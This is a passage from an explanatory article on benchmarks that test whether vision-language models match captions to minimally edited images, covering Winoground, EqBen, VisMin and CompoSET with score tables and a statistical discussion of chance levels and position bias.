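No model reached chance on the text-to-image or group score. The human figures are probably too low, because people saw one image and one caption at a time and said whether the two matched. All ten people who judged "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them" said it matched both images. One shows a child looking through the glass and the other shows a child holding it at their side, a difference that is easier to notice when the images are seen together.

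Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022) examined all 400 Winoground items in *Why is Winoground Hard?* and found that many test something besides word order. In 38, a crucial detail is small, blurred or hidden in the background. Another 56 have an unusual image, and 50 have an awkward or otherwise unusual caption. Some require outside knowledge, such as the French words for hot and cold. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites 19.5% as the share of items that need complex reasoning. Other items may be too easy because the shared word changes its meaning, as in "banana split". Only 171 items had none of these complications.

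CLIP's group score was zero on the 38 items with a hard-to-see detail, which is weak evidence about its grasp of language. But the models also did badly on the 171 straightforward items, so the complications alone do not explain the poor results.

Diwan and colleagues also had each model search all 800 Winoground images for the one that fits a caption. CLIP ranked the right image first 32.9% of the time and in its top two 54.4% of the time, so it often found the right pair of images but chose the wrong one. LXMERT, an older model, ranked the right image in its top two only 10.1% of the time. LXMERT's low Winoground score may therefore reflect a failure to recognise what the pictures show, whereas CLIP's is better evidence of trouble with word order.

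The two photographs in an item also differ in far more than the captions mention. CLIP reached 80.8% in the image-to-text direction on 26 items whose two captions describe quite different things, such as "presenting the watch" and "watching the present". Testing whether a model can match one specific difference requires images that are otherwise alike.

### Small changes to images: EqBen and VisMin

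Changing one thing in a picture is harder than changing one word in a caption. *Equivariant Similarity for Vision-Language Foundation Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) roughly defines a minimal visual change as one that alters the foreground and keeps the scene and background. Its benchmark, EqBen, has about 250,000 items. Many use two frames from the same video, and others use images from a 3D graphics program or from Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from text.

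The graphics program gives the most control, because it can move, add or recolour an object and leave everything else in place. These are group scores in percent for that part of EqBen:

| Model | Location | Counting | Attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.8 | 5.8 | 22.4 |
| BLIP | 1.2 | 10.6 | 44.4 |
| FIBER | 11.3 | 19.7 | 69.6 |

Scores depended heavily on the source of the images. CLIP's group score was 79.0% on the Stable Diffusion images and 3.3% on one set of video frames. Wang and colleagues suggest that Stable Diffusion learned from data similar to the models' training data, and that its paired images may differ more in their pixels than people notice.

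Awal, Ahmadi and colleagues (2024), in *VisMin*, edited everyday photographs instead. For a photograph of a dog on a couch, a language model proposed changing "dog" to "doll", and an image model repainted only that part. To test counting and spatial relations, they generated whole scenes and then removed objects or swapped their positions. A program discarded about 75% of the edited images. People then checked the rest in four steps, each requiring four out of five to agree, and 26% passed the first step. 22% of the spatial images looked natural, compared with 80% of those with a changed attribute. After all the checks, 2,084 items remained.

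Awal and colleagues also made 64,392 similar examples for training. The table gives group scores in percent before and after training on them:

| | Object | Attribute | Spatial relation | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83.1 | 76.9 | 76.2 | 86.4 |
| GPT-4o | 93.4 | 87.1 | 46.8 | 68.4 |
| CLIP | 78.1 | 57.8 | 1.5 | 18.2 |
| CLIP after training | 86.4 | 75.9 | 1.3 | 72.3 |
| Idefics2 | 67.6 | 67.0 | 4.8 | 47.0 |
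| Idefics2 after training | 93.3 | 86.7 | 69.3 | 80.5 |

Training greatly improved CLIP's counting but not its handling of spatial relations. Idefics2, which answers in words, learned both from the same examples. The data therefore contained enough information about position, and CLIP probably failed because of how it compares images with text or how it learns. Some of Idefics2's gain may come from familiarity with this kind of image and question, though, since its group score on Winoground was 22.5% both before and after training. *MinCU* (2026) is a more recent benchmark of minimal changes between two images.

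### CompoSET

Delisle and Perona (2026), in *CompoSET*, combined small edits with crowded, natural-looking scenes. They started from 80 scenes and made about 22 edited versions of each, 1,776 items in all. The 16 types of edit fall into four categories:

| Category | Types of edit | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and appearance | Change an object or its colour, pattern, material, shape or transparency; swap two objects' colours or materials | 977 |
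| Quantity | Change a number; remove an object | 204 |
| Spatial relations | Move one object; swap the positions of two | 199 |
| Activity and state | Change an action, pose or state; swap who does what to whom | 396 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a description of each scene, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image drew it. Sonnet then compared the picture with the description, corrected the description and proposed edits. After a second check, Gemini redrew the scene with instructions to change only the named element. Sonnet also wrote each pair of captions at three lengths. The shortest might be "a red metal tin" and "a blue metal tin", while the longest also describes the surroundings.

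One of the two researchers reviewed every item. The edit in the picture had to match the edit in the caption, no other object could appear, disappear or move, the number of named objects had to stay correct, and the caption had to make clear which object it meant. The review removed 511 of 2,287 attempts, or about 22%. In a separate check of 300 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged possible unintended changes, and a person verified them. The person confirmed unintended changes in only two pairs. However, the check would have missed any change Gemini did not flag, and nobody measured whether a second reviewer would have agreed with the first.

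On average, an edit changed 8% of the pixels, compared with about 97% between the paired images in Winoground. Edits to poses, actions and roles changed more of the image, at 21–31%. The scenes are also busier, with an object detector finding an average of 20.7 objects in each, not counting people, compared with 5.1 in Winoground.

Delisle and Perona tested 22 dual encoders. The best, Google's SigLIP-2 SO400M/14, had a group score of 13.9%, below the 16.7% expected from random scores. CLIP's smallest version scored 4.4%. Items from one scene are not independent, so the researchers resampled whole scenes to calculate the best model's 95% interval, which runs from 12.4% to 15.5%.

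The same SigLIP-2 model scored 49.5% on BiVLC, a benchmark whose second image is generated separately from the foil. Delisle and Perona conclude that the apparent progress of dual encoders on earlier tests is probably an artefact of paired images that differ in many ways. This is plausible, but the differences in CompoSET's images are also harder to see. A change to one of 20 objects may be too small for a model that shrinks the image before processing it. The 38 Winoground items with hard-to-see details pose a similar problem.

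Longer captions made the task slightly harder. SigLIP-2's score fell from 14.6% with the shortest captions to 12.4% with the longest, where the edited words are a smaller part of the text. The choice of edit mattered far more than the choice of scene, since 94.7% of the variation in how often models passed an item was between edits to the same scene. A benchmark with one edit per scene would show very little of this variation.

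### Changed colours and swapped colours

CompoSET's most informative comparison is between two kinds of colour edit. If a red tin becomes blue, a model can succeed by noticing a blue tin. If a red tin and a blue bottle exchange colours, both colours are present before and after, and both captions mention them. The model then has to work out which colour belongs to which object. These are group scores in percent:

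| Model | Colour changed | Colours swapped |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP B/32 | 20.4 | 2.2 |
| NegCLIP | 30.6 | 3.2 |
| SigLIP-2 SO400M/14 | 36.2 | 3.5 |
| DreamLIP | 52.4 | 18.6 |

All 22 models did worse on swapped colours, and 21 of them scored 5.8% or less. Poor visual perception cannot easily explain this, because a swap recolours two objects instead of one. NegCLIP gained almost nothing here, even though its extra training included captions with swapped words. DreamLIP, the only model to score above 5.8%, was trained on detailed descriptions of each image and on several short extracts from them. That training may have taught it more about which property goes with which object, although one model is not much evidence.

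### Asking a model to choose

Models that answer in words need a different procedure. Delisle and Perona gave three commercial models a 200-item subset and asked four questions about each item. In two of the questions, the model had to pick the caption that fits an image, and in the other two it had to pick the image that fits a caption.

Such questions are open to position bias, a tendency to pick whichever option comes first, or second, regardless of content. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the right image 76.5% of the time when it came first and 30.0% when it came second. The average is about 53%, barely better than guessing, but a tester who always put the right image first would have reported 76.5%. Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned towards the second option. The researchers therefore asked every question twice, with the options in both orders, and averaged the results. These are the scores in percent:

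| Model | Image-to-text | Text-to-image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5 | 47.0 | 42.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.5 | 17.0 | 13.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.5 | 16.0 | 12.0 |

Sonnet's group score of 42.5% is about three times that of the best dual encoder. With 200 items, its margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so the lead is not due to chance. Sonnet also wrote both captions in each pair, so its style cannot give away the answer, but it may have proposed edits that it finds easy to recognise. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so current systems may score higher.

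In this procedure the model answers four separate questions, so tossing a coin for each would get all four right 1/16 of the time, or 6.25%. The 1/6 chance level, or 16.7%, applies only when all four comparisons use the same four scores. Haiku's 13.0% and Gemini's 12.0% are below 16.7% but about twice the 6.25% expected by chance here.

Position bias can also push a score below chance. If the tester always shows the two images in the same order and the model always picks the first, it will be right for one caption and wrong for the other, so its text-to-image score will be zero. This might help explain why LLaVA scored 91.8% on spatial relations in VisMin when it chose between captions, but 7.8% when it chose between images. Awal and colleagues attribute such gaps mainly to a lack of training with several images at once. LLaVA accepts only one image, so they joined the two into a single picture.

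### What a below-chance score means

A group score below chance cannot alone show that a model prefers the wrong answer. Delisle and Perona draw that conclusion from a below-chance score for swapped colours, writing that the encoders "systematically prefer the wrong assignment rather than guess".

Chance is 1/6 only if the four scores are interchangeable, so that every order is equally likely. Real scores are not like that. A model may give one image higher scores with any caption, or one caption higher scores with any image. Consider these scores:

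| | Base caption | Foil caption |
|---|---|---|
| Base image | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Foil image | 0.29 | 0.28 |

Each caption scores higher with its own image (0.30 against 0.29, and 0.28 against 0.27), so the item passes in the text-to-image direction. The base image also scores higher with its own caption. But the foil image scores 0.29 with the base caption and 0.28 with its own, so the item fails in the image-to-text direction and adds nothing to the group score. The model's scores still reflect the edit, since the matching pairs add up to 0.58 and the mismatched pairs to 0.56.

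Any four scores can be split into an average m and three effects: α for the image, β for the caption and γ for the match between them.

- s(base image, base caption) = m + α + β + γ
- s(base image, foil caption) = m + α − β − γ
- s(foil image, base caption) = m − α + β − γ
- s(foil image, foil caption) = m − α − β + γ

Subtracting these from each other shows that the image-to-text direction passes when γ > |β|, and the text-to-image direction when γ > |α|. The group score requires γ to be larger than both |α| and |β|. In the example, α = 0, β = 0.01 and γ = 0.005, so the model's bias toward the base caption is twice as strong as its response to the match.

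If the scores are interchangeable, each of the three effects has a 1/3 chance of being the largest in size, and γ has a 1/2 chance of being positive, so the probability that γ is both is again 1/6. But if a model barely responds to the edit, so that γ is tiny and β is not, its group score will be close to zero whatever the sign of γ. If a model really does score the wrong match higher, γ is usually negative.

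A tester can check whether a model reacts correctly to the edit by counting how often the two matching image-caption pairs have a higher total score than the two mismatched pairs. This should happen about half the time for a model that does not react to the edit, and less often for one that tends to score the mismatched pairs higher.

With the swapped colours, γ is likely to be tiny. A model that responds only to which words a caption contains would give both captions the same score, apart from small differences due to wording. It would score zero on the test if the captions tied exactly, because a tie is not a pass, and close to zero if it slightly favoured the same wording every time. Delisle and Perona incorrectly say that such a model would score at chance.

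Their own analysis of What's Up, a set of photographs of two objects in different positions, supports this reading. When the choice was between "on" and "under", CLIP picked the right caption for 92.2% of the "on" photographs but only 22.3% of the "under" ones. It was right about both photographs in 14.6% of pairs. These three figures together imply that it was almost never wrong about both. CLIP nearly always chose "on", so its low score reflects a fixed preference for that word rather than for the wrong match. The results for "in front of" and "behind" are less clear. CLIP was right about both photographs in 3.9% of pairs and, by the same arithmetic, wrong about both in about 13%, which is weak evidence that it favoured the wrong caption.

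Some images make almost any caption more probable, and this effect can be just as damaging. Delisle and Perona scored the open model Qwen2-VL by the probability it assigned to each caption given each image. Because of this effect, it passed only 0.5% of items when matching a caption to the right image (text-to-image), compared with 36.5% when matching an image to the right caption (image-to-text). Its group score of 0.5% results mostly from the scoring method.

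A score above chance also needs careful interpretation. If two images are so alike that α is almost zero, a model passes in the text-to-image direction whenever γ is positive, which could happen half the time by luck. The best dual encoder scored 29.6% in this direction on CompoSET, above the nominal chance level of 25%, but that alone does not prove that it understood the edits.

A low score can still matter in practice. Search engines use dual encoders because they can store the image vectors in advance and compare them with each new query. When someone searches for a red tin, the ranking depends on the text-to-image comparison, which a preference for one caption doesn't affect. The model in the worked example would therefore rank the two pictures correctly despite failing the item. However, the best dual encoder ranked the pictures correctly for both captions in fewer than a third of CompoSET's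 items.
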